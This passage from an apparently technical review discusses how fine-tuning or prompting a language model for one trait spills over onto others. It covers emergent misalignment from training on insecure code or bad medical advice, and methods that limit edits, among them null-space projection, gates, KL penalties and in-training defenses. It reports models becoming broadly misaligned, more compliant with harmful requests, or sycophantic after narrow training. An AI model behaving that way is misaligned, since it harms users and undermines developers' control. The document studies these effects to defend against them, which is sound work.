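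Clusters also don't reliably predict the effects of training on a particular trait. Cooperation clusters with honesty and rule-based ethics, but supervised fine-tuning on cooperative replies increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, averaged over the three models. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Correlations between human traits would predict the opposite of all four changes. This may be because the models learned to go along with whatever the user wants, including harm to someone else.

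But some of the apparent spillover from cooperation could be an effect of fine-tuning on almost anything. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and decreased care for the user by 0.99.

### Spillover without any weight change

The system prompts change no weights, yet their ratio of off-target to on-target change was also between 0.20 and 0.31. If side effects shrank along with the weight update, the prompts should have had none.

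System prompts and supervised fine-tuning tended to spill over onto the same traits. Across all pairs of a target trait and another trait, the rank correlation between the two methods' spillover was 0.58, where 1 would mean that both methods put the pairs in the same order. This figure covers only the two chat models, since the base model takes no system prompt.

A shared set of persona representations would explain the similarity. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on "persona vectors", activation directions for traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all moved the activations along the same vectors.

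The similarity could also have less interesting causes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of the example replies for fine-tuning, apparently under prompts much like the ones Hunter and colleagues later used as system prompts. If a prompt for cooperation makes Claude's replies more punitive, a model trained to imitate them will become more punitive too. Some traits may also change easily no matter which trait is targeted, which would raise the correlation without any specific link between traits.

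Whatever the cause, the result extends Ibrahim and colleagues' finding with warmth prompts to a wide range of traits. A developer can give a model a trait without changing any weights and still get about the usual amount of spillover, so a smaller weight update does not guarantee trait locality.

Restricting a weight update could still be useful. A prompt works through the model's existing response to instructions, while a carefully chosen weight edit might change the trait in a different way, with fewer side effects. A correlation of 0.58 also doesn't show that developers can rely on prompts to predict what an edit will do, since many pairs of traits behaved differently under the two methods.

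A prompt is also easier to undo than an edit to the weights. A developer who deletes the prompt gets back the same model as before, and a prompt can be used in one product without affecting another. An edit merged into the weights acts in every conversation and remains during any later training. A separately stored adapter falls in between because the developer can detach it. The same amount of spillover can therefore do more harm when it comes from a permanent edit.

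### Evidence against a pure persona account

In its strong form, the persona selection model would explain all of an assistant's behavior by the character it plays. Marks and colleagues do not commit themselves to this, and say they are unsure how complete the theory is. Hunter and colleagues conclude that it is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". The table shows how well various predictors matched the spillover they observed from supervised fine-tuning:

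| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for the same trait in the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

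Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had noticeably different side effects, though they targeted the same traits in the same models with adapters of the same rank. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model were easier to predict from supervised fine-tuning in a different model than from reinforcement learning in the same model. If training for a trait simply selected the character who has it, the training method should matter much less.

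A defender of the theory could argue that the two methods give the model different evidence. Fifty written replies contain many cues about their author, while a reward depends on one trait. An earlier experiment by Hunter and colleagues supports this. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on replies from three other models, which were not written to show any target trait. When the replies came from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits closely followed the differences between Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38 for a Nemotron model, which was no better than chance. This argument preserves the theory, but it means that a developer can no longer predict the side effects from the name of the trait.

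The third row of the table is harder to reconcile with the strong form. Hunter and colleagues call the average effect of fine-tuning for other traits "drift". Drift predicted spillover as well as a system prompt for the right trait did, and a forecaster can use it without knowing which trait the developer trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed strongly toward the base model (correlation 0.88), as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the training that had made the model an assistant.

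Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure or insecure code moved their chat models' activations about equally far back toward the base model's. But when the models were trained with adapters, only insecure code also moved the activations along the misalignment direction. So a fine-tuned model can lose some of its assistant character without becoming malicious. A developer who sees a side effect should compare it with the effect of training on neutral examples before blaming the target trait.

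Spillover also depended on which trait was trained. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across all the supervised fine-tuning runs, the effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A. To find out which harmless traits raise power-seeking when trained, a developer therefore can't rely on training a model to seek power and seeing what else changes.

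Emergent misalignment may be a breakdown of the assistant character rather than a switch to a toxic one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports this interpretation with a questionnaire about moral values, which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model answered while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but sometimes reached the top of the scale on loyalty, authority or purity. None of them matched the answers of models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, and some other character might fit better. If the interpretation is right, researchers will not always be able to predict an edit's side effects by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples.

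## Whether tighter limits on an update make its effect narrower or broader

Adapters of lower rank than the rank-32 ones that Hunter and colleagues used seem likely to cause less spillover, because training has fewer ways to change the model. But there is also an argument that a tighter limit makes side effects worse, and some experiments on emergent misalignment support it.

### Two arguments about capacity

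The first argument is that an update with less capacity changes less. When an adapter is trained on considerate replies, some of its directions are used for the intended trait, and any spare ones can pick up incidental features of the examples, such as frequent exclamation marks. A lower rank leaves fewer spare directions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) describes a similar hypothesis, that training fewer parameters keeps a model from moving far from the original. The capacity argument assumes that training uses capacity for the intended change first, and that each side effect needs capacity of its own. If so, side effects should increase with rank and be greatest under full fine-tuning.

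The second argument is that side effects need no capacity of their own. To change its behavior only in some contexts, a model also has to recognize those contexts, which may take more directions than changing its behavior everywhere. Suppose the model already has a broad disposition that would produce the training replies, and that strengthening it takes only one direction. Suppose also that training finds whichever change lowers the loss most within the rank limit. Then a low rank favors strengthening the broad disposition, and spillover should fall as a higher rank makes the narrow solution possible.

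For example, suppose the training data contain five kinds of security hole in equal numbers. One direction can teach the model one kind, which lowers the loss by 1 on a fifth of the examples, or by 0.2 on average. Or it can strengthen a malicious persona, which lowers the loss by 0.5 on every example. At rank one, strengthening the persona therefore lowers the average loss more. At rank five, the model can learn all five kinds separately, which lowers the loss by 1 on every example without strengthening the persona.

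A low-rank update can still have a narrow effect. A rank-one update can act on medical prompts alone if the model has a channel active only on those prompts. The second argument therefore applies only where the model lacks a direction that picks out the right contexts or lacks one that produces the right behavior in them.

It also applies only partly to trait edits. A developer wants an agreeable assistant to be agreeable on almost every prompt, so the edit doesn't need to recognize a topic. Canceling an overlap with another trait needn't increase the rank either, because 2.78 units of agreeableness minus 2.22 units of deference is still a single vector. But an assistant that gives way on taste but not on fact has to tell the two apart, which could take more capacity than giving way on both.

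### Misalignment at ranks 1 to 64

The clearest evidence for the second argument comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four ranks. They collected 800 replies from each version to eight questions unrelated to code, and counted misaligned replies using the same thresholds as Betley and colleagues.

| Rank | Misaligned, share of all replies | Misaligned, share of coherent prose replies | Rate of insecure code | Coherent replies |
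|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Drake and Eberstadt's main measure divides by all replies, including incoherent ones. Betley and colleagues divided by coherent replies only, which gives higher figures. For example, the rate in their repeat of the original Qwen experiment is 6.6% of coherent replies but 4.8% of all replies.

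The misalignment rate fell with each increase in rank, as expected from the second argument. It fell by a factor of eight overall, partly because models trained at higher ranks answered more of the questions in code. Among coherent prose replies, it fell by a factor of five. The rate of insecure code rose, though unevenly, so models trained at higher ranks probably learned the narrow task better.

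In a separate comparison on the same data, Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning produced misaligned replies only 0.34% of the time, against 3.41% for rank-32 adapters. The 0.34% should be compared with this 3.41% rather than with 5.1%. They used four random seeds per method in this comparison, but trained only one model at each rank in the table. Full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. They also tried three learning rates and one to three passes over the data, and full fine-tuning never produced misalignment in more than 1.6% of coherent prose replies.

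The activations followed a similar pattern. Drake and Eberstadt computed the cosine between the average change in activations after training and the misalignment direction. It was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. The total change was much smaller at rank 1 (a length of 88) than under full fine-tuning (about 154), so the smaller change had the broader effect. Over four seeds, the cosine under full fine-tuning averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code, so the negative value is not specific to insecure code.

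The pattern may not extend to many other models. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at low ranks. Gemma 2 27B learned to write roughly twice as much insecure code (about 21%, against 10%), but its rate of misaligned replies was only 1.7%, against 0.5%, and that difference could be due to chance.

Runs with the same settings also vary. The rank-32 rate was 3.41%, 4.75% and 5.1% in different parts of the study, and in one training run only one of 251 coherent prose replies was misaligned. With one model per rank, the differences between neighboring ranks could easily be noise, though the drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is harder to explain that way.

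### Distance and capacity

Full fine-tuning can have a broad effect. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train models on bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32B model's replies and about 24% of the 7B model's were misaligned. When they trained the 32B model on good medical advice, about 1% of its replies were misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the contrast between bad medical advice and insecure code by two factors: the capacity of the training method, and the "distance" between the training task and broad misalignment. In their account, insecure code is distant, and training builds a dedicated solution for it if the method has enough capacity. Otherwise, training strengthens the misaligned persona the model already has, because that is the easiest way to make the training replies more likely. Bad medical advice is closer, so learning to give it leads to broad misalignment whatever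 the capacity. A higher rank should therefore reduce broad misalignment from insecure code but not from bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt did not train adapters on the medical data, so they tested only part of this prediction.

To test whether the persona lowers the training loss, they pushed the original model's activations along the misalignment direction and measured the slope of the loss. On insecure code the slope was −0.52, so moving toward the persona made the training replies more likely, while random directions had a slope of about zero. But the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit did not depend on the security holes. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was only about −0.004, as we would expect if the model had learned the task in another way. In the 7B model the slope was near zero from the start, which could explain why low ranks had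 no special effect there.

The size of the slope after full fine-tuning also put four datasets in the same order as their rates of misalignment. Ratings of how openly harmful the training replies were did not:

| Training data | Rated harmfulness (0–100) | Size of slope | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
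| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four datasets would fall into the matching order by chance one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative. They measured these slopes in models that had finished training, so a developer could not use them as a forecast.

The account is hard to refute without an independent measure of distance. Drake and Eberstadt tried to compute one from activations, but it barely distinguished medical advice from code. Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, which looks like a counterexample. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to broad misalignment in that model, but they cannot measure this.

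### Tests of norm and rank

Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters produce updates that differ in norm as well as rank, so the norm might explain why insecure code had a narrow effect. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by repeating full fine-tuning with a penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖² added to the loss, where θ₀ are the original weights and θ the current ones. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their original values.

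| λ | Misaligned replies | Rate of insecure code | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Shrinking the update did not make full fine-tuning behave like a low-rank adapter. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters rather than its norm. However, the two largest penalties stopped the model from writing any insecure code, so there was no reason to expect a persona for that task to emerge. A penalty that reduced the norm but preserved the narrow skill would be a better test, since even the smallest penalty they tried removed most of the skill. They also trained only one model at each penalty strength λ.

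Another possibility is that full fine-tuning strengthens the persona but other changes hide the effect. Drake and Eberstadt split a weight update into a sum of rank-one pieces and kept only the R largest, which should expose a hidden persona if the pieces that strengthen it are among the largest. For insecure code, the resulting change in activations had a negative cosine with the misalignment direction at every R they tried, from about −0.12 at R = 1 to −0.08 for the whole update. A rank-32 adapter gave +0.14. Their test of behavior was inconclusive, because the truncated updates produced at most 1.5% misaligned replies and the updates from secure code had a similar effect.

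For bad medical advice, misalignment rose steadily with R until it approached the rate for the whole update. So a broad effect isn't always a low-rank change. (The persona still seems to be involved, since steering a 7B model away from it during medical training roughly doubled the misalignment.)

But cutting an update down to rank one after training is different from training at rank one, which searches for the best solution within that limit. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, rank-one adapters trained on bad medical advice in 9 of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers still misaligned the model. Training on insecure code had little effect on a model of this size at any rank Drake and Eberstadt tried, so the choice of data can matter more than the rank.

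### Other studies of rank, layers and training time

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, proposed a version of the second argument in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). It predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank can learn little and one of very high rank can learn the narrow task. FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Misalignment peaked near rank 50, while the loss on new examples of insecure code kept falling as rank rose.

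The peak is weak evidence, as FAR.AI acknowledges. Only around 2% of replies were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, about the model's wish and about making a quick buck. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which shouldn't happen if the limit on rank were the only cause. For ranks above 192, the researchers had to store the model's weights in 4 bits, and they lacked the memory for full fine-tuning. Models that had learned the task better also replied with code more often, and the judge tended to mark these replies incoherent, which removed them from the count.

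FAR.AI's results and Drake and Eberstadt's differ at low ranks. Misalignment rose with rank up to about rank 50 in one study and fell from rank 1 onward in the other. The studies used different models, one specialized in code and the other general, and some different training settings. A developer could not use these results to choose a safe rank.

Limiting an edit to one layer does not guarantee a narrow effect either. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an adapter in a single layer. The effect was strong when the adapter was in layer 21 or 41 of the model's 64, moderate in layer 31 and almost absent in layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, which fits FAR.AI's curve better than Drake and Eberstadt's. These comparisons are based on scatter plots of judge scores and a manual check of replies, not on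 rates of misaligned replies.

*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* also extracted a fixed vector from each rank-32 adapter and added it to the original model. The vectors produced serious misalignment only when scaled to 20 to 150 times their original length, and the model was then less coherent than with the adapter. Even in one layer, the adapter evidently did more than add a constant vector.

Ranks are hard to compare partly because other settings often change too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, trains a single rank-one adapter with a scaling factor, α, of 256, but its rank-32 adapters cover all the target matrices with an α of 64 and half the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the size of an adapter's update depends mainly on α rather than on the rank. A difference between two such models could therefore come from the rank or from any of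 the other settings.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, kept the rank at 32 and varied the model. Fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12. They measured misalignment by how much worse a model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, which excludes ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

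The order in which these models learned counts against the second argument. If strengthening a persona were the easiest way to learn to write insecure code, broad misalignment should appear early in training. But in the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. The argument could still hold if the persona helps only to reduce the last part of the loss, after training has made the easier improvements. Models trained on bad medical advice did become misaligned early, after learning 38.6% of the task on average, perhaps because the advice overlaps with the test questions about harm and safety.

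Other evidence suggests that the broad solution fits the training data well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to find a solution with fewer side effects. They found no strong run that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. A narrow solution may still exist, since they tried only some of the possible schedules.

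### Forgetting and changes of character

The best evidence for the first argument comes from measurements of forgetting. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and adapters of ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on coding instructions, accuracy was 50.9% with rank-64 adapters and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. Models trained with higher-rank adapters forgot more. After training on mathematics instructions, the adapters' advantage almost disappeared, and accuracy was 56.7% with rank-256 adapters and 55.9% with full fine-tuning.

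Low-rank adapters had also learned less. On a Python programming test, they scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes over the data, while full fine-tuning scored 49.7% after eight. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned equally well. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and forgot less, but in mathematics full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

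Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when they performed the new task equally well, but forgot more with some choices of α and learning rate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary adapters still caused a substantial drop in performance outside the training domain.

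*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on several tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9% on earlier tasks, while low-rank adapters lost only 0.6%. But full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy across all tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%. The adapters probably forgot less partly because they had learned less.

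A model can keep its capabilities while its character changes. Multiple-choice tests of common sense measure whether a model can find the right answer, not whether it will give that answer to a user who believes a wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models passed standard tests of knowledge but gave more wrong answers to such users. Drake and Eberstadt found that an update can also do more damage to a model's replies in general while changing its character less. After unpenalized full fine-tuning on insecure code, only 59% of replies were coherent, compared with 92% at rank 32, but the fully fine-tuned model was less misaligned.

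The two arguments can therefore both be right. A low rank may limit how much knowledge a model loses and also make a broad disposition the most efficient use of the few directions available. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites a finding that adapters shift token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and mostly in places such as the beginnings of sentences. In an agreeable assistant, the first words of a reply often determine whether it accepts the user's claim, so even a small shift there could matter.

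Different parts of a model's character can also change separately. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected runs showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness on a standard test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviors had changed. The overall rate could therefore fall between rank 1 and rank 64 while one kind of behavior that the eight questions barely test, such as sycophancy, increases.

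## Limiting an edit's effect on chosen inputs

The rank of an update is a poor predictor of its side effects, so a developer may prefer to limit them directly. The developer can choose a set of inputs and require the edited model to process them exactly as before, or to keep its output probabilities on them close to the original ones. Either limit can apply to an update of any rank or sparsity, but it covers only the chosen inputs.

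### Null-space projection

Null-space projection removes the part of an update that acts on a set of protected activations. Let the columns of K₀ be the activations that a weight matrix W receives on the protected inputs. The directions perpendicular to all of these columns form the null space. If the columns of Û are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. PK₀ is therefore zero, and a developer who replaces the update Δ with ΔP gets

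(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Protecting some inputs from an edit can increase its side effects on others. Suppose a layer has three channels, the protected activations are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a rank-one edit reads along a = (2, 1, 1). Projection changes a to (0, 0, 1), so the edit no longer affects either protected input. But if the prompt it was meant for has activation (2, 1, 1), the dot product there falls from 6 to 1, and the developer has to make the edit six times as strong to restore its effect. On an unprotected prompt with activation (0, 0, 2), the edit then adds 12b instead of 2b.

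If the developer also protected (0, 1, 1), the protected activations would span all three dimensions and P would be zero, so no edit to this matrix could satisfy the constraint. The same problem arises in real models. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) applied null-space projection to fact-editing methods, using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate the activations to protect. The edited matrix in Llama 3 8B takes inputs with 14,336 dimensions, so 100,000 activations can span the whole space. To leave room for edits, *AlphaEdit* treated eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ as part of the null space if their eigenvalues were no more than 0.01.

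The protection is therefore approximate. If the eigenvalues describe an average over the protected activations, the second-moment formula allows an average squared effect of up to 0.01 times the squared norm of the update. A rare input may also get little protection, because it contributes little to the average. If one activation in 10,000 has a component of 10 along some direction and the others have none, the eigenvalue is 100/10,000 = 0.01, and the edit can still have its full effect along that direction.

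Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using deliberately false statements from the CounterFact benchmark. Afterwards, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This was still a large drop, though smaller than MEMIT's, which took the score to 51.6%. On a second benchmark, the score on unrelated questions stayed at about 32%.

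This method can't separate traits that appear on the same prompt. For example, a developer may want the model to answer a question about taxes more considerately but just as honestly as before. Protecting the activations on that question would stop the edit from acting on them, but without that protection the projection does nothing to preserve honesty. The method is better suited to protecting inputs on which the trait should not show, such as requests to complete a line of code.

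### Interference between successive edits

AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits, but does not rule them out. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, studied how such changes accumulate. They write each edit as αβᵀ, where β determines how strongly the edit responds to an input and α is the vector it writes. If k is the activation for one edited fact, the other edits together add Σ αᵢ(βᵢ·k) to the output. The squared length of this sum is

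Σ (βᵢ·k)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·k), summed over all pairs i, j of other edits

The interference is therefore small if each edit responds weakly to the other edits' facts, and it grows more slowly if the edits write in perpendicular directions.

Cao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits responded much less to one another's facts than MEMIT's did. Interference still built up, and once it passed a certain level, the success rate fell sharply. Their method, DeltaEdit, chooses β as AlphaEdit does but pushes each new α toward directions that earlier edits did not use. After 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new fact was the most likely answer for 93.8% of edits, compared with 85.9% for AlphaEdit. Both methods scored about 53% on unrelated prompts.

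Limiting α is closer to what a trait edit needs, because it restricts what the edit changes rather than where it acts. But DeltaEdit avoids only the directions that earlier edits wrote along. Like the Gram-matrix correction, it can't protect a trait unless someone supplies that trait's direction.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives the score on neighboring CounterFact questions that should have kept their answers:

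| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.1% | 66.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 66.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 83.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, the models also preferred the new answer for only about half of the edited facts, no better than guessing between two answers. But at 10,000 edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 97.8% of them. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether this recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation, which also makes the sudden drop at 5,000 harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests dropped sharply after about 5,000.

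After only 2,000 edits, the scores based on answer probabilities matched the published ones, but the text the edited models generated was often incoherent. Fixing a fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited model but not the edited ones. Either a second fault remains, or the edits damaged the models' writing in a way the probability scores did not reflect.

A developer who edits one trait is unlikely to make thousands of edits, so choosing which inputs to protect is probably a bigger problem for them than interference accumulating across edits.

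### Input gates

A rank-one update already acts as a soft gate, because its effect on an input is proportional to a·x. A developer can make the gate hard by adding a detector g(x) that equals 1 when it finds some condition and 0 otherwise:

Wx + g(x) b(a·x)

When the detector outputs 0, the layer behaves exactly as it did before the edit. If the detector gives one output for a whole conversation and that output is 0, every reply in that conversation has the same probability as in the original model. This guarantee is stronger than AlphaEdit's approximate one, and it holds even if the unaffected activations span the whole activation space.

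But the guarantee depends on the detector. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be gentler with grieving users, who send 5% of messages. The detector flags 95% of these messages but also 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 messages, it turns the edit on for 475 from grieving users and 190 from other users, so 29% of the activations are mistakes. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more grieving users. A missed message gets the original model's reply, while a false alarm applies the full edit, with its side effects, to a message it wasn't meant for.

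A reply is more likely to contain an error if the detector runs separately on each token. If the detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 18% of 200-token replies. One error can affect the rest of the reply, because attention carries the change to later positions and the model conditions on every token it has already written.

Ju and colleagues' method pushes activations across a classifier's boundary and includes a kind of gate. For each generated token, it skips any layer whose classifier already labels the activation as the target personality. If the target is agreeableness and a layer's classifier wrongly labels the activation as agreeable, the method doesn't edit that layer.

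A classifier can also detect the intended trait when the reply doesn't show it. When the prompt asked for a neurotic character and the edit aimed for an agreeable one, only 1.7% to 3.3% of replies counted as agreeable, depending on the model. The edit worked much better for some other pairs of traits. A detector built from such a classifier could indicate that the edit had succeeded even when users would see no agreeableness in the replies.

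### Why gates do not separate traits

A gate controls which inputs an edit acts on, so it can provide input locality but not trait locality, because the layer adds the same vector b whenever the gate is open. Suppose an adapter raises agreeableness by 10 points and sycophancy by 3 on every message. If a gate opens on 20% of messages, the average increases fall to 2 points and 0.6 points, but their ratio stays the same, and sycophancy still rises by the full 3 points on messages that open the gate.

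Most trait edits should also act in nearly every conversation, so the gate would rarely turn them off. And restricting an effect to certain prompts doesn't make it any narrower on those prompts, as the models with a trigger for insecure code showed.

A gate can still help when a side effect occurs mostly on recognizable inputs. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models showed the largest increase in errors when the user stated a false belief, so a developer could turn off the warmth adapter whenever a message contains a factual claim. But some users need both warmth and accuracy, such as a grieving person who wrongly believes that a missed vitamin caused a relative's death. The assistant may agree with the false belief if the adapter stays on, or correct the person coldly if it is turned off.

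### Penalties on output divergence

A third approach limits how much the model's output probabilities change. The developer adds a penalty to the training loss for the KL divergence between the edited model's output distribution and the original's. The penalty depends only on the outputs, so the developer doesn't need to know how the edit spreads inside the network.

A small KL divergence between the edited model and the original limits how much the probability of any behavior can change, including behaviors the developer didn't name in advance. Suppose the edited model's divergence from the original averages 0.0001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a 200-token reply has a divergence of 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence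 of D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). Here √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so the probability of any behavior that a judge could recognize in the reply, such as endorsing a false belief, changes by at most 0.1 on average over the sampled prompts.

A change of 0.1 is large for a rare behavior. Comparing the probability of the behavior before and after the edit gives a tighter limit. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, a behavior that originally appeared in 0.1% of replies could rise to about 1.2%. The limit also applies only to the average across prompts. If the whole divergence fell on 1% of the prompts, each of those prompts would have a divergence of 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would allow any change in behavior on them.

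The limit also can't be this tight on prompts where the edit is supposed to work. Suppose an assistant opens with an acknowledgment of the user's feelings in 20% of replies, and the developer wants 90%. Any model that does this must have a divergence of at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats

per reply, or 57 times the budget in the example. With 1.15 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any other behavior on these prompts to change by up to 0.76. So a divergence limit loose enough to permit a strong trait edit guarantees almost nothing about other traits on the same prompts. It's more useful on prompts where the developer wants no change.

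The penalty must also cover replies that the edited model would write. Summing the per-token divergences gives the divergence over whole replies only if the developer averages that sum over the edited model's own replies. The divergence can be small on fixed training replies and still be large after an opening that doesn't appear in them.

### Trials against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a divergence penalty and several alternatives could stop narrow training from having broad effects. They trained rank-32 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, using insecure code or subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security. A good defense would prevent misaligned answers to general questions but let the model learn what the examples taught. The defenses were:

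- a KL penalty, computed on the same examples as the main training loss
- a penalty on changes to the activations at every fifth layer
- preventive steering, which adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant
- ordinary examples of good replies, mixed into the training data

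For the last defense, the most successful version chose examples that already-misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. It left out refusals, which tended to make later replies incoherent. These examples amounted to 5% of the training data. The table gives results for the 7B model, averaged here over the four datasets:

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, general questions |
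|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Training without a defense | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty eliminated over 90% of the broad misalignment but nearly halved what the model learned in the trained field. The selected examples did slightly better on general questions without hurting the narrow task, though the model remained much less coherent than with the KL penalty. Each result comes from a single training run and depends heavily on the strength of the defense.

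The KL penalty impaired learning on some harmless tasks but not others. On the three harder versions of an algebra task that swapped the meanings of the operators, the model reached between 30% and 38% accuracy when trained without a defense, and 1% or less with the penalty. The original model would almost never give the required answers, so learning them requires a large divergence from that model. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

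Preventive steering didn't hurt supervised training on these harmless tasks, but it kept a 3B model from improving at grade-school mathematics when Kaczér and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defense and to 87.7% with a KL penalty. With preventive steering, it was 66.0% at the weaker strength and 38.3% at the stronger one.

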